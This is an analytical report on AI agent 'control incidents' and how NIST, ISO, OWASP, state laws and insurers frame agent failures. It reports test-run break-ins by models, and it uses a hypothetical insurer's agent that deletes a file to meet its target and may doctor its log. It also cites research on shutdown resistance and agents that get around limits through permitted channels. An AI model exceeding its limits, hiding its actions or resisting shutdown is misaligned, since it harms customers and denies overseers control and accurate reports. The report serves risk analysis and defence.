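Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one per 47,000. Most of those runs probably gave the model no way to reach an outside system, so the rate among runs that did could be far higher.

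The developers and their critics disagreed about causes, much as Amazon and the Financial Times had. Meta attributed its case to a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, a security company that also ran the tests in Google's three cases. Irregular said the Meta episode involved the same test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. One faulty set-up led to break-ins by two developers' models, which supports Meta's explanation but also means that more than one model would use such an opening. Industry critics blamed the developers' own security lapses.

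Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, called the Hugging Face case the first cyberattack "conceived, designed, and executed by AI". OpenAI named several causes, saying the incident showed a need for better alignment of the model, better protections during testing and better monitoring.

Some of these cases may also involve model error. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a fictional scenario, with a secret hidden on another machine on the network. A model told this might mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise.

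### What counts as a control incident

The agencies' central term is "SI control incident". Such an incident has four elements:

- One or more AI agents take an action.
- The action is significant.
- The action is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.
- The action compromises a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or to keep people in charge. The limit can be explicit or implicit.

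A control incident can happen while a company is developing, testing or using an agent, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. At the insurer, a near-miss might be a clerk noticing the open claim and refusing the agent's request to delete Hartley's file. The company would then know that its agent had tried to have a file deleted while a claim was open.

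These elements come close to the definition of model misbehaviour. "Implicit" limits are those an agent should have inferred. But the agencies' definition does not depend on what was in the agent's notes or reasoning, so it can also include a model error. The agent that mistook the Hartley twins for one person crossed an implicit limit against deleting real customers' files. A company can therefore record a control incident before it knows whether the cause was misbehaviour or error.

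The guidance sets a much lower threshold than earlier writing on the subject. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), used "loss of control" for failures of human oversight with "potentially catastrophic consequences". Few insurers will ever log an incident of that kind, but several may log one in which an agent deleted a file it was told to keep.

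The agencies exclude cases in which an outsider gave the order. They count an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately planted in the model. If the insurer's agent deleted the Hartley file because of an instruction in an email's white text, the deletion would not be a control incident. If the agent then altered its log to hide the deletion, and the white text had not mentioned the log, the alteration could still be one.

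A footnote compares control incidents with cybersecurity incidents, which NIST had already defined. Information or a system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's models were the source of an incident and Hugging Face's servers were the target. A control incident can also happen without a computer breach, for example when an AI system makes an unauthorised payment, messages an outsider or moves a machine.

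The same footnote lists "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as an example of a control incident. Under the agencies' definition, a company can find that an employee set the permissions wrongly and still have to record the agent as the source. In disputes over earlier failures, people often treated a bad setting and a badly behaved model as rival explanations. Identifying the source is separate from assigning blame, and the employee may well deserve some.

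Two terms are open to argument. One is "significant", which each company has to define for itself because the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. At the furniture shop, one late refund is trivial, but 60 a month may be significant.

"Adversarial source" is harder to apply. The shop's agent grants late refunds after customers complain. If a complaining customer is an adversary, the customer instructed the refund and there was no control incident. If the customer is only annoyed, no operator or adversary directed the payment, and it is an unauthorised financial transaction of the kind the footnote mentions. Most of the shop's customers are surely only annoyed, but a few may complain a second time because they have learned that it works.

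### The Kiro outage under the new definition

The guidance is voluntary and appeared ten months after the Kiro outage, so Amazon had no duty to apply it. Applying it to the outage as an exercise, though, moves the argument away from permissions. The table lists the facts the classification depends on, none of which has been settled publicly.

| Open fact | Suggests a control incident | Suggests something else |
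|---|---|---|
| What the engineers asked Kiro to do | Repair or adjust a running service | Rebuild the environment from scratch |
| Whether anyone approved the deletion | A setting that trusted such commands in advance let it through | An engineer read the plan and agreed to it |
| What limits applied | An instruction to keep the service running, or an obvious need to | No rule, written or understood, against replacing that environment |
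| How serious the outage was | 13 hours, as the newspaper's sources said | A "brief" interruption to one reporting tool, as Amazon described it |

The second row probably matters most. If an engineer approved a plan to delete the environment, the engineer directed the action, and "user error" is a fair label. If the engineer had only told Kiro weeks earlier to trust certain commands, they did not direct it to delete anything in particular. The definition doesn't mention approvals, so Amazon could argue that trusting a command in advance is a form of instruction. But then almost anything an unattended agent does would count as instructed.

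The table omits the breadth of the engineer's role because that breadth does not decide the question. Amazon's spokesperson said the role had "broader permissions than expected", so Amazon had intended a narrower limit than the one in force. If the intended limit ruled out deleting the environment, Kiro crossed an implicit limit. That would answer a possible objection from Amazon that Kiro compromised no control because it stayed within its permissions.

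On the newspaper's account, with no engineer approving the deletion, the outage fits the definition fairly well.

The label would have affected what Amazon did next. After blaming user error, Amazon trained staff, added peer review and kept its internal review private. For a control incident, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend collecting and analysing evidence, checking containment before agents resume work, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Johnson reports that the agencies also want a company's executives, once told the risks, to help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

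### Who the guidance is for

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the main concern is models that developers have not yet released or that run with reduced safeguards. An insurer that rents an agent is only marginally part of this audience, although the definition of a control incident expressly includes incidents during use.

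A deployer has to work out alone which practices fit. The insurer can adopt the definitions, keep a list of near-misses and decide who may restart an agent, but it cannot inspect how the developer trained the model. According to Johnson, the agencies also caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent, a warning that applies to companies of any size, including the insurer. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitoring during tests because of the volume of data.

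Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has also written guidance on incidents, for organisations that deploy and operate AI, including their senior managers and security teams. It argues that established schemes such as NIST's SP 800-61, a standard guide to computer incidents, do not adequately cover "uncontrollable abnormal behavior". The US agencies based their practices on the same guide, and acknowledge that agents' unpredictability and ability to act autonomously raise considerations beyond it. The two governments have identified much the same gap, but only Japan's institute has written primarily for companies like the insurer.

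### Lessons for ordinary businesses

Many businesses could reasonably decide that none of this concerns them. The summer's break-ins came from tests that told models to hack, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced, and these businesses don't run such tests. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, published nine days before the guidance, accepted that the cases "may not be broadly applicable" to firms that don't test advanced hacking models.

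The security executives Alspach interviewed drew lessons from them anyway. Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv called the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern", and others said businesses could no longer assume that an AI provider's safeguards would meet their needs. The executives work for firms that sell help with this problem. Their advice was mostly familiar: businesses should know which agents are running, what they can reach and who owns them. Rocky Giglio of Cloud Security Pros called the answer "good security practice", with some new controls for agents.

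The experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) rejected the more alarming accounts of the summer. They argued that companies can largely control the risks with established security measures, which are much the same controls that salespeople recommend.

The summer's incidents are relevant to businesses mainly as examples of agents pursuing an assigned goal past a limit. The insurer's agent is more likely to do that than to hack another company, because nobody asks it to hack. TechTarget draws the same lesson for businesses, pointing out that an agent can cause trouble without any malicious aim. However, the incidents are poor evidence of how often this happens in an office, because developers designed the tests to push models towards hard goals.

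### The companies on the receiving end

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. One of the guidance's practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes setting up channels through which outsiders can report an incident. But both are tasks for the organisation whose agent caused the harm, and they help a victim only if that organisation knows what its agent did. When Hugging Face was the victim, it knew before the organisation responsible did.

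A victim also needs its own plan. SANS, which trains security professionals, has a self-assessment that asks firms whether their response plan covers a vendor's internal test breaching their systems, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their customers. The insurer's existing plan was probably written for a criminal attacker who won't respond to calls, whereas an AI developer will respond and may hold detailed records of everything its agent did.

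Compensation is less certain. Johnson reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that existing law may not make clear whether developers are liable for their agents' hacks.

A developer that opened its reporting channel to customers as well as outside victims could also notice rare failures scattered among many companies.

### Containment and control

Verma (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, makes a different criticism of the response to the summer's events. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* argues that developers moved quickly to contain their agents, but the ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind what the agents can do. Containment limits where an agent can go, while control also requires knowing what it is doing inside those limits and being able to change it.

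The agencies recognise part of this. Two of their ten practices concern monitoring, and their definition covers actions that never leave the company. Johnson reports that they also encourage independent testing of new models. Critics want more of this testing to go to established security firms, since Anthropic and OpenAI depend heavily on a few small research organisations, including METR.

But when NIST, NSA and CISA recommend adversarial testing under their first practice, they mean testing the control measures. A developer that follows this advice learns whether its controls hold, but not necessarily how often the model tries to get past them. The only practice in the recovery stage is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. After losing Hartley's file, the insurer could do that and still restart the agent with the same target.

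## How a framework's account of failure reaches a firm's controls

Whether the insurer changes its agent's target before restarting it will depend partly on which department handles the question. Frameworks seldom reach that department in their original form. One person turns a framework's categories into a checklist or supplier questionnaire, and another, assigned to answer it, looks for a control the company can prove it has.

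### One risk on its way through a company

Suppose a large employer buys group cover from the insurer and wants to know how the insurer manages the risk that an agent acts outside its task. The employer's purchasing team starts from OWASP's entry on Excessive Agency, which applies regardless of why the model malfunctioned. The team needs questions that a supplier can answer in one line, so it writes, "Do your AI agents have only the permissions they need? Attach evidence." The question is sensible, but it covers only the agents' permissions and not the model's malfunction.

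Regulators also send out forms. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, describes a four-part evaluation tool from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate. After a pilot, the NAIC planned to extend the tool nationwide in November.

The narrowing can also begin earlier, in a framework's definitions, as Anthropic (2026) argued in a March filing to NIST. SP 800-61, NIST's guide to computer incidents, defines an incident as an event that endangers a system "without lawful authority", and all seven of its examples begin with an attacker. Its advice on detection concentrates on unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. The insurer's agent logs in with valid credentials and deletes a file that its account is allowed to delete, so a security team that built its alerts from this guide would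 not be alerted.

Someone then has to take responsibility for the form. One in five respondents to ISACA's poll did not know who was ultimately responsible for AI failures, so the wording of the question may well decide who gets it. This question mentions permissions, so the insurer's sales staff forward the form to the security department. The table shows how four possible owners would probably treat the same risk, though a good lawyer or security chief may recognize more of the risk than their row suggests.

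| Owner | Likely reading of the risk | Control already to hand | Proof for the auditor | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The agent's account can reach too much | Access management software | A list of the account's permissions | The agent deletes a file that it has permission to delete |
| Legal | The vendor may refuse to pay for damage | Contract terms | A signed contract | The insurer wins compensation after losing the file |
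| Compliance | Staff may misuse the agent | A policy and a training course | Attendance records | A trained clerk approves a deletion marked "duplicate" |
| A team that tests models | The agent may break rules to reach its target | Trial runs on a copy of the database | A report that counts the violations | A violation too rare to appear in the trials |

Many companies have no team that tests models. Large banks do, because US supervisors expect them to check the models they use for lending and trading. But Monitaur reports that the supervisors' current guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore gives banks no reason to have their model testers check those systems, though they still can.

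The security department will probably use the access management software the insurer already pays for, since adding an agent's account to it might take an afternoon. To test the agent's behaviour, someone would have to copy the database, invent tasks that tempt the agent to break a rule, and judge the results. In the trade press, Rheault's *AI Governance Meets Reality* (2026) also extends AI governance from policies to identity, network, cloud and access controls. Even discussions of agents' behaviour can treat it as a difficulty for access control. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists the questions in NIST's project on agent identity, including how to enforce least privilege "when agent behavior may be unpredictable".

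Finally, the auditor or customer asks for proof of the controls, and the security chief sends an accurate list of permissions. The insurer has dealt with the risk that an agent's account has too many permissions, which by now has replaced the original risk that the agent acts outside its task. CPA Practice Advisor's headline figure, that 74 percent of enterprises call themselves audit-ready for AI, concerns this last step, so a company can be ready to prove its controls and still lack the one that would have saved Hartley's file.

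### Laws that refer to a framework

Legislators can make a voluntary framework more attractive by rewarding companies that follow it. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a company that has broken the law escapes liability if it discovered the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile. Other nationally or internationally recognised AI risk frameworks also qualify, presumably including ISO/IEC 42001.

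A company can also qualify for the same defence without a framework if it discovers the violation through testing (including red-teaming), through feedback from someone else, or by following a state agency's guidelines. On paper, then, Texas gives companies a reason to test as well as to document.

The framework defence matters less than it first appears, because courts must already presume that a company used reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise. The law also gives a company 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general gives notice, and private citizens cannot sue under it. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the company doesn't cure and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that a court finds incurable.

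The main prohibitions for businesses in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act concern what a person intends, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* reports that the bill's sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, described its aim as preventing and responding to harm from the misuse of AI. An agent that deletes a customer's file without being asked breaks none of these prohibitions, so a company's legal reason to adopt NIST's profile has little to do with the failures of its own agents.

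After a consumer complaint, the Texas attorney general may demand information including any metrics the company uses to evaluate the system's performance and any known limitations. A company that has never tested its agent for rule-breaking has no metrics or known limitations of that kind to report. The defence also refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so if NIST adds a category for model misbehaviour, the Texas benchmark will change without a vote in Texas.

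Colorado tied its law to frameworks more closely, then removed the link. Its 2024 act covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or lending. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers had to use reasonable care, and could demonstrate it with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. Compliance with a recognised framework also formed part of a defence, according to Plural's *SB24 205* (2024). Legislators replaced the act by large majorities, and the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026. According to LawFuel, they removed annual impact assessments and mandatory risk programmes aligned with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, among other things.

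The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mentions neither NIST nor ISO. For decisions from 1 January 2027, it requires companies to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, to keep records for at least three years, and to offer human review after an unfavourable outcome where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to overrule the system, and must consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output".

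The clerk who approved 300 deletions in an afternoon would fail that standard if it applied, but the law exempts narrow data-processing tasks that make no inference about a consumer. It also treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurers' algorithms.

In one respect, the replacement comes closer to addressing failures that originate in the model than a reference to NIST's profile would. Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and about updates likely to affect its outputs, including changes to the model. In a discrimination case, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer in proportion to each one's responsibility, and neither company can use a contract to shift its share to the other. Cloud vendors' charts, by contrast, assign each duty in advance.

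### Insurance against AI losses

Insurers could give companies another reason to follow a framework by making it a condition of cover, but so far there is better evidence that they are excluding AI. Fenwick, a law firm, explains that older policies covered AI risks implicitly. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involved an AI system, and a policy for technology companies might pay for software errors. Insurers now address AI explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it.

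The most widely discussed exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers and is unrelated to the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001. Its parent company, Verisk, issued optional general liability forms dated January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes their definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-based learning system that can create content or responses, including code. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

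In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a broader "absolute" exclusion for the use or development of AI, written for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

It isn't clear how many companies these exclusions will affect. A lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the Verisk forms. But insurers that get permission don't have to add the exclusion to a policy, and Insurance Journal notes that customers may resist it at renewal.

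As these sources describe them, the exclusions depend on whether AI was involved, not on why it failed or which controls the customer had, so a company gets no credit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The exclusions also give companies a financial reason to classify a loss as user error, because the policy may cover a clerk's mistake but won't cover damage arising out of generative AI. Much will depend on how broadly courts read "arising out of", since a clerk's mistake and an AI system can both contribute to the same loss. Amazon was protecting a product's reputation when it made its "user error" statement about Kiro, and ordinary businesses may soon have a reason to make similar statements to protect insurance claims.

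### What companies asked NIST for

The widest public view of what companies want comes from their replies to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published in January. More than 80 organisations sent substantive comments in March. Wallsten and Lam (2026) analysed them in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

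The most common position, taken by Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations, was that NIST should extend its existing documents to cover agents instead of starting again. In NIST's own review, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found similar agreement that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The table sorts the requests Wallsten and Lam saw most often.

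| Request | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| A version of existing NIST guidance for agents | Guidance |
| Fixed rules outside the model that can block an action | Access control |
| An identity for each agent, with limited credentials | Access control |
| Least privilege across tools, interfaces and code | Access control |
| Monitoring during use, with rollback | Monitoring and recovery |
| Human oversight that increases with the stakes | Human review |
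| Standard evaluations | Testing |

Filers had a good reason to prefer limits outside the model. Most regarded prompt injection as the greatest threat, and two cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences more than 90 percent of the time. Wallsten and Lam report that the filers explicitly rejected "the model will refuse" as a control.

Standard evaluations could include behaviour testing, depending on which tests are used. Researchers at Princeton University called for ways to measure reliability, and argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to succeed between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time. An insurer with 5,000 tasks a year would expect five failures a year at the lower rate and one every 20 years at the higher rate. By the rule of thumb from the Kiro case, confirming the higher rate would take about 300,000 test runs without a failure. A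 reliability test would also detect misbehaviour if breaking a rule were the easy way to finish some of the tasks.

A few filings are mainly about the agent itself. Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* asks for ways to detect an agent that departs from its authorised purpose "even when its credentials are valid". The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, cites research on models that resist being shut down. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an association of AI developers, notes that agents carry many of the risks of their underlying models.

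Anthropic gave the fullest account. It described a category of harm that NIST's documents lack, in which an agent that nobody has compromised or misused stays within its permissions but does something the user never meant to allow. In one example, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. Least privilege would be hard to apply here because each permission is reasonable on its own.

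Anthropic says these cases are neither bugs nor user errors, but a third example is less convincing. A user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from one person, and the agent deletes both groups when the user wanted only the overlap deleted. The instruction literally asks for both groups, so user error is a fair description. Anthropic makes the model, so it also has an interest in claiming that nothing malfunctioned. The company also says that the software and environment around a model determine how much damage a failure does, and those are largely the customer's responsibility. It mainly asked for shared vocabulary, and the US agencies' definition of a control incident supplied some in October.

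Several companies that filed comments asked NIST for measures that match what they sell. Okta, which sells identity management, wants NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domains. Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, warned of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. These companies know their subjects well and may be right. Wallsten and Lam do not think any one company could dominate the result, because the filers sell many different parts of the technology. They are more concerned that everyone else will have to build for whichever design NIST chooses.

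They also predict that NIST's guidance will become binding in practice, as courts use it to judge negligence and government buyers and insurers adopt it. The Texas defence supports this prediction, but Colorado's reversal and the insurers' exclusions show that lawmakers and insurers can also do without frameworks.

### What surveys of companies measure

Filings show what companies want from NIST, but companies may run their own agents quite differently. Surveys should be a better guide to what they do, but the figures from four recent ones don't show how many companies limit their agents' access compared with how many test their agents' behaviour. Schellman asked about the benefits of governance, ISACA about who is responsible, Deloitte about how mature governance is, and SailPoint about unintended actions by agents.

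The closest available count covers the controls that consultancies recommend in their playbooks, where access controls far outnumber behaviour tests. Companies may follow this advice closely, loosely or not at all.

Even a survey that asked about testing could mislead. The furniture shop could truthfully answer yes to "Do you test your AI agents before deployment?" because it ran 200 sample conversations, yet its agent grants late refunds every day. A better question would be "In the past year, have you given an agent tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to finish, and counted how often it broke the rule?" The survey could then ask for the number of runs and the result.

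Anthropic says in its filing that most security evaluation concentrates on the model, and that deployers often ask how well a model resists prompt injection without checking how much damage a successful attack could do. This is one developer's impression, without figures. If it is typical, companies look beyond access and do test models, but mainly for resistance to attackers, the kind of failure that security lists describe best.

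Developers can measure other behaviour too. In Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of its turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate on the simplest. A firm could use a questionnaire to ask a vendor for a figure like that, or for how often an agent breaks its customer's rules.

Surveys of incidents also miss whatever companies fail to notice. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that experts think agents may already be doing unsanctioned things inside businesses without the businesses' knowledge. It also mentions a report that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking into tens of thousands of cases in which their agents breached security. An insurer without those two companies' logs and staff might find no such cases and report none in a survey.

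### Does the framework cause the controls?

Frameworks and controls match fairly well. Most frameworks barely cover model misbehaviour, and the controls that companies request and advisers recommend mostly limit access. But the evidence does not show that the frameworks cause this match. At least four other explanations fit the same pattern, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why companies would favour access controls | What to expect if it is the main cause |
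|---|---|---|
| Framing | The list they follow has no entry for misbehaviour | Managers who get a list with that entry choose more behaviour tests |
| Habit | Security staff already manage permissions | Choices depend on the owner's department, whatever the list contains |
| Cost | Behaviour tests take time and skill | A free, ready-made test increases testing under any list |
| Available products | Vendors sell more access tools | Testing spreads when large vendors add it to their software |
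| Liability | A list of permissions satisfies auditors and courts | Choices change when the law or the audit changes |

Existing controls can also shape a framework, as when Okta asks NIST to write identity management into its guidance. A company that already has those controls will match the guidance when it later adopts it.

NIST's request for comments mentioned models that nobody has compromised but that pursue misaligned objectives or engage in specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. The insurer's agent did this when it deleted Hartley's file. Filers still asked mostly for limits on access, which counts against the idea that companies neglect behaviour testing mainly because of a missing category. The evidence is not strong, because the request was about security, the filers chose to take part, and no comparison group received a request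 without the category.

How a framework explains failure probably matters most for who owns a risk and what an auditor accepts as proof. A security department would probably, and rightly, start with permissions whatever the framework's list of risks contained. Whether the company then tests the agent is more likely to depend on the list, because nobody is looking for a risk that has no entry and no owner.

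An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give several hundred risk managers the same description of an agent, the same budget and the same priced menu of controls. Half would get an ordinary list of risks. The other half would get the same list with one more entry, "the agent crosses a limit although nobody directed it to". Suppose 10 percent of the first group buy a behaviour test and 20 percent of the second group do. The number of managers needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, is roughly

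*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two shares, 0.15, and *d* is the difference between them, 0.10, so *n* is about 200. If the researchers also made the test free for a random half of each group, they could use the same 400 managers to find out whether cost matters more than the list. Recording each manager's department would help show the effect of habit.

Managers spending imaginary money may choose differently at work, so the experiment would need to be paired with a study of real companies. Comparing companies in Texas, which rewards framework users, with companies in Colorado, which has stopped doing so, would mainly show whether laws lead companies to adopt frameworks, not whether a framework's list of causes changes what they do. Many companies also operate in both states, which would make the two groups hard to separate.

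Insurance regulators are better placed, because they already send companies a common form. They could add a question to a random half of the forms, asking whether any AI agent might act against its instructions and how the company knows. A year later, examiners would ask both groups for their test records, since an insurer can answer the question without doing any new tests.

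## What the frameworks share, where they differ and what they omit

Few frameworks include anything like a question about agents acting against their instructions, so such a question would be new to most insurers. The table compares the sources of failure each framework names, whom it makes responsible, the controls that follow, and what could still go wrong in a firm that complied fully.

| Framework | Sources of failure it names | Who is responsible | Main controls | What could still go wrong |
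|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework and generative AI profile | Model error, misuse, attack, users who trust too much | Whoever the organisation chooses for each risk | Testing, provenance records, disclosure of incidents | An agent breaks a rule to reach its target, and staff log a false statement |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Poor or tampered data, complex settings, unknown limits of new technology | Top management | Policies, risk assessments, records, audits | A certified shop's agent grants 60 late refunds a month |
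| Vendors' responsibility charts | Attack, broad access, harmful content, some misread objectives | Mostly the customer | Filters, permissions, approvals, logs | One model makes a rare wrongful deletion at many firms, and nobody adds them up |
| Consultancies' playbooks | Attack, model error, misalignment that they trace mainly to weak management | The board, and an owner for each agent | Identity, access, registers, logs | Two agents on one model check each other and miss the same record |
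| OWASP's security lists | Excess permission, attack, model error, rogue agents | The team that builds the application | Least privilege, approvals, limits outside the model | An agent deletes the wrong files without exceeding its daily limit |
| US incident guidance of October 2026 | An AI system that acts without instruction | The organisation that runs the agent | Containment, monitoring, evidence, reporting | A firm strengthens containment and restarts the agent with the same target |

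### The common pattern and its exceptions

Apart from the October guidance, these frameworks mostly cover who may use a model, what it can reach, who approves its work and which records the firm keeps. A firm that follows them will learn a lot about its own arrangements but little about how often its chosen model crosses a limit. Most of the duties fall on the firm that deploys the agent, and few on the developer.

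The frameworks differ most on access. OWASP and the consultancies treat permissions as central, while ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's generative AI profile largely leave them to separate security standards. A firm that used only ISO/IEC 42001 might assess its risks carefully and still let an agent delete everything. With only OWASP's lists, it might restrict permissions tightly but put nobody in charge of what the agent does within them.

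Some documents do discuss model misbehaviour, including the Microsoft red team's list, Forrester's playbook, AWS's advice on its most independent agents and OWASP's entry on rogue agents. But most of these documents are for specialists, and the matching control is often missing or comes late.

Even a scheme written for agents can have this gap. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) names misalignment as a risk and argues that NIST, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and OWASP lack a unified way to govern agents while they run. Its own controls are logs, human approval, and autonomy that increases as an agent proves itself. The insurer's agent might prove itself for months only because every failing record so far had been easy to correct.

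### What the wider literature includes

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a much larger collection of frameworks, does have a category for model misbehaviour. It contains 1,725 risks extracted from 74 published frameworks and classifications. The team went through 17,288 articles to find them, according to *1,725 Ways AI Could Go Wrong*, akesha's blog summary of the work.

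The researchers classified each risk by its cause and by the kind of harm. The cause covers whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The harms fall into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the definitions, in which "intentional" means only an expected outcome from pursuing a goal. The table applies the scheme to the five versions of the Hartley deletion.

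| What happened to Hartley's file | Cause | On purpose? | Closest subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk asked for the wrong deletion and approved it | Human | No | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| The IT department gave the agent too much permission | Human | No | None that fits well |
| An outsider hid an instruction in an email | Human | Yes | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| The agent mistook twins for duplicates | AI | No | Lack of capability or robustness |
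| The agent deleted the file to reach its target | AI | Yes | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |

Unlike NIST's profile, the repository separates model error from model misbehaviour. It is weakest on misconfiguration, the cause of failure that security teams know best. Its nearest subdomain covers weaknesses that somebody exploits, but an agent with too many permissions can do damage without anyone exploiting it.

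According to akesha, 42 percent of the risks trace to AI systems, 38 percent to humans, and 21 percent to neither alone or to no clear cause. These are shares of the entries on the frameworks' lists, not of real failures, and a framework with 100 entries counts ten times as much as one with ten. The 42 percent also includes every kind of model error, such as invented facts, so it does not measure how much attention the frameworks give to misbehaviour.

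The shares also depend on which frameworks the researchers include. An MIT Sloan article on the 2024 version gave 51 percent for AI and 34 percent for humans. The first version that year covered 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and the team has since added 31 more. A lower share for AI in a later version therefore doesn't mean that AI systems became less dangerous. The initiative calls its collections living datasets and instructs AI assistants to check the current pages before giving exact counts.

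The repository's sources differ from the documents a risk manager usually receives. The nine sources added in December 2025 included preprints, a British government discussion paper and a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that has "loss of control" as one of its four main headings. Academics and governments can list any danger to society, including some, such as the concentration of power, that no single firm could assign to an owner. Enterprise frameworks have to be shorter, but that does not explain why they omit rule-breaking agents, a problem that an individual firm can have and can do something about.

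A lack of knowledge does not explain the omission either. NIST's 2024 profile left out speculative risks, yet a separate NIST page on cheating in evaluations notes that researchers have long known AI systems can "exploit loopholes in the tasks we give them". Coverage is also thin in places in the wider literature, where only 7 percent of the 74 frameworks, or about five, cover risks from AI systems interacting with one another, according to akesha.

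### Merging three frameworks

A firm might try to fill the gaps by combining frameworks. Dhiman reconciles ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act in a single taxonomy, so that a firm can keep one set of controls and evidence for all three. The taxonomy has eight domains: accountability, risk assessment, data, transparency, human oversight, robustness and security, monitoring, and suppliers.

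None of the eight domains is for model misbehaviour. The insurer could file the Hartley deletion under human oversight and add an approver, under robustness and test the agent's accuracy, or under suppliers and write to the vendor. All of these are reasonable, but none would lead the insurer to check whether the agent breaks rules to reach targets. Dhiman derived the domains from the three documents, so a category missing from all three could not appear among them.

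Dhiman explains that the AI Act's risk tiers depend mainly on a system's intended purpose, such as assessing creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. A system meant to tidy duplicate records would probably fall in a low tier because that purpose is harmless. But misbehaviour is a departure from what people intended, so a system's intended purpose is a poor guide to how it might misbehave.

Dhiman's two worked examples are a system that helps radiologists prioritise scans and one that scores loan applicants. Both provide information for a decision, and neither uses tools to carry out a task itself. Dhiman describes the taxonomy as conceptual and not yet supported by field studies. It should achieve its main purpose, which is to save firms duplicate paperwork.

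### How much the model matters

The omission matters more if some models break rules much more often than others. If they all broke rules equally often, a firm would lose little by ignoring rule-breaking when choosing a model.

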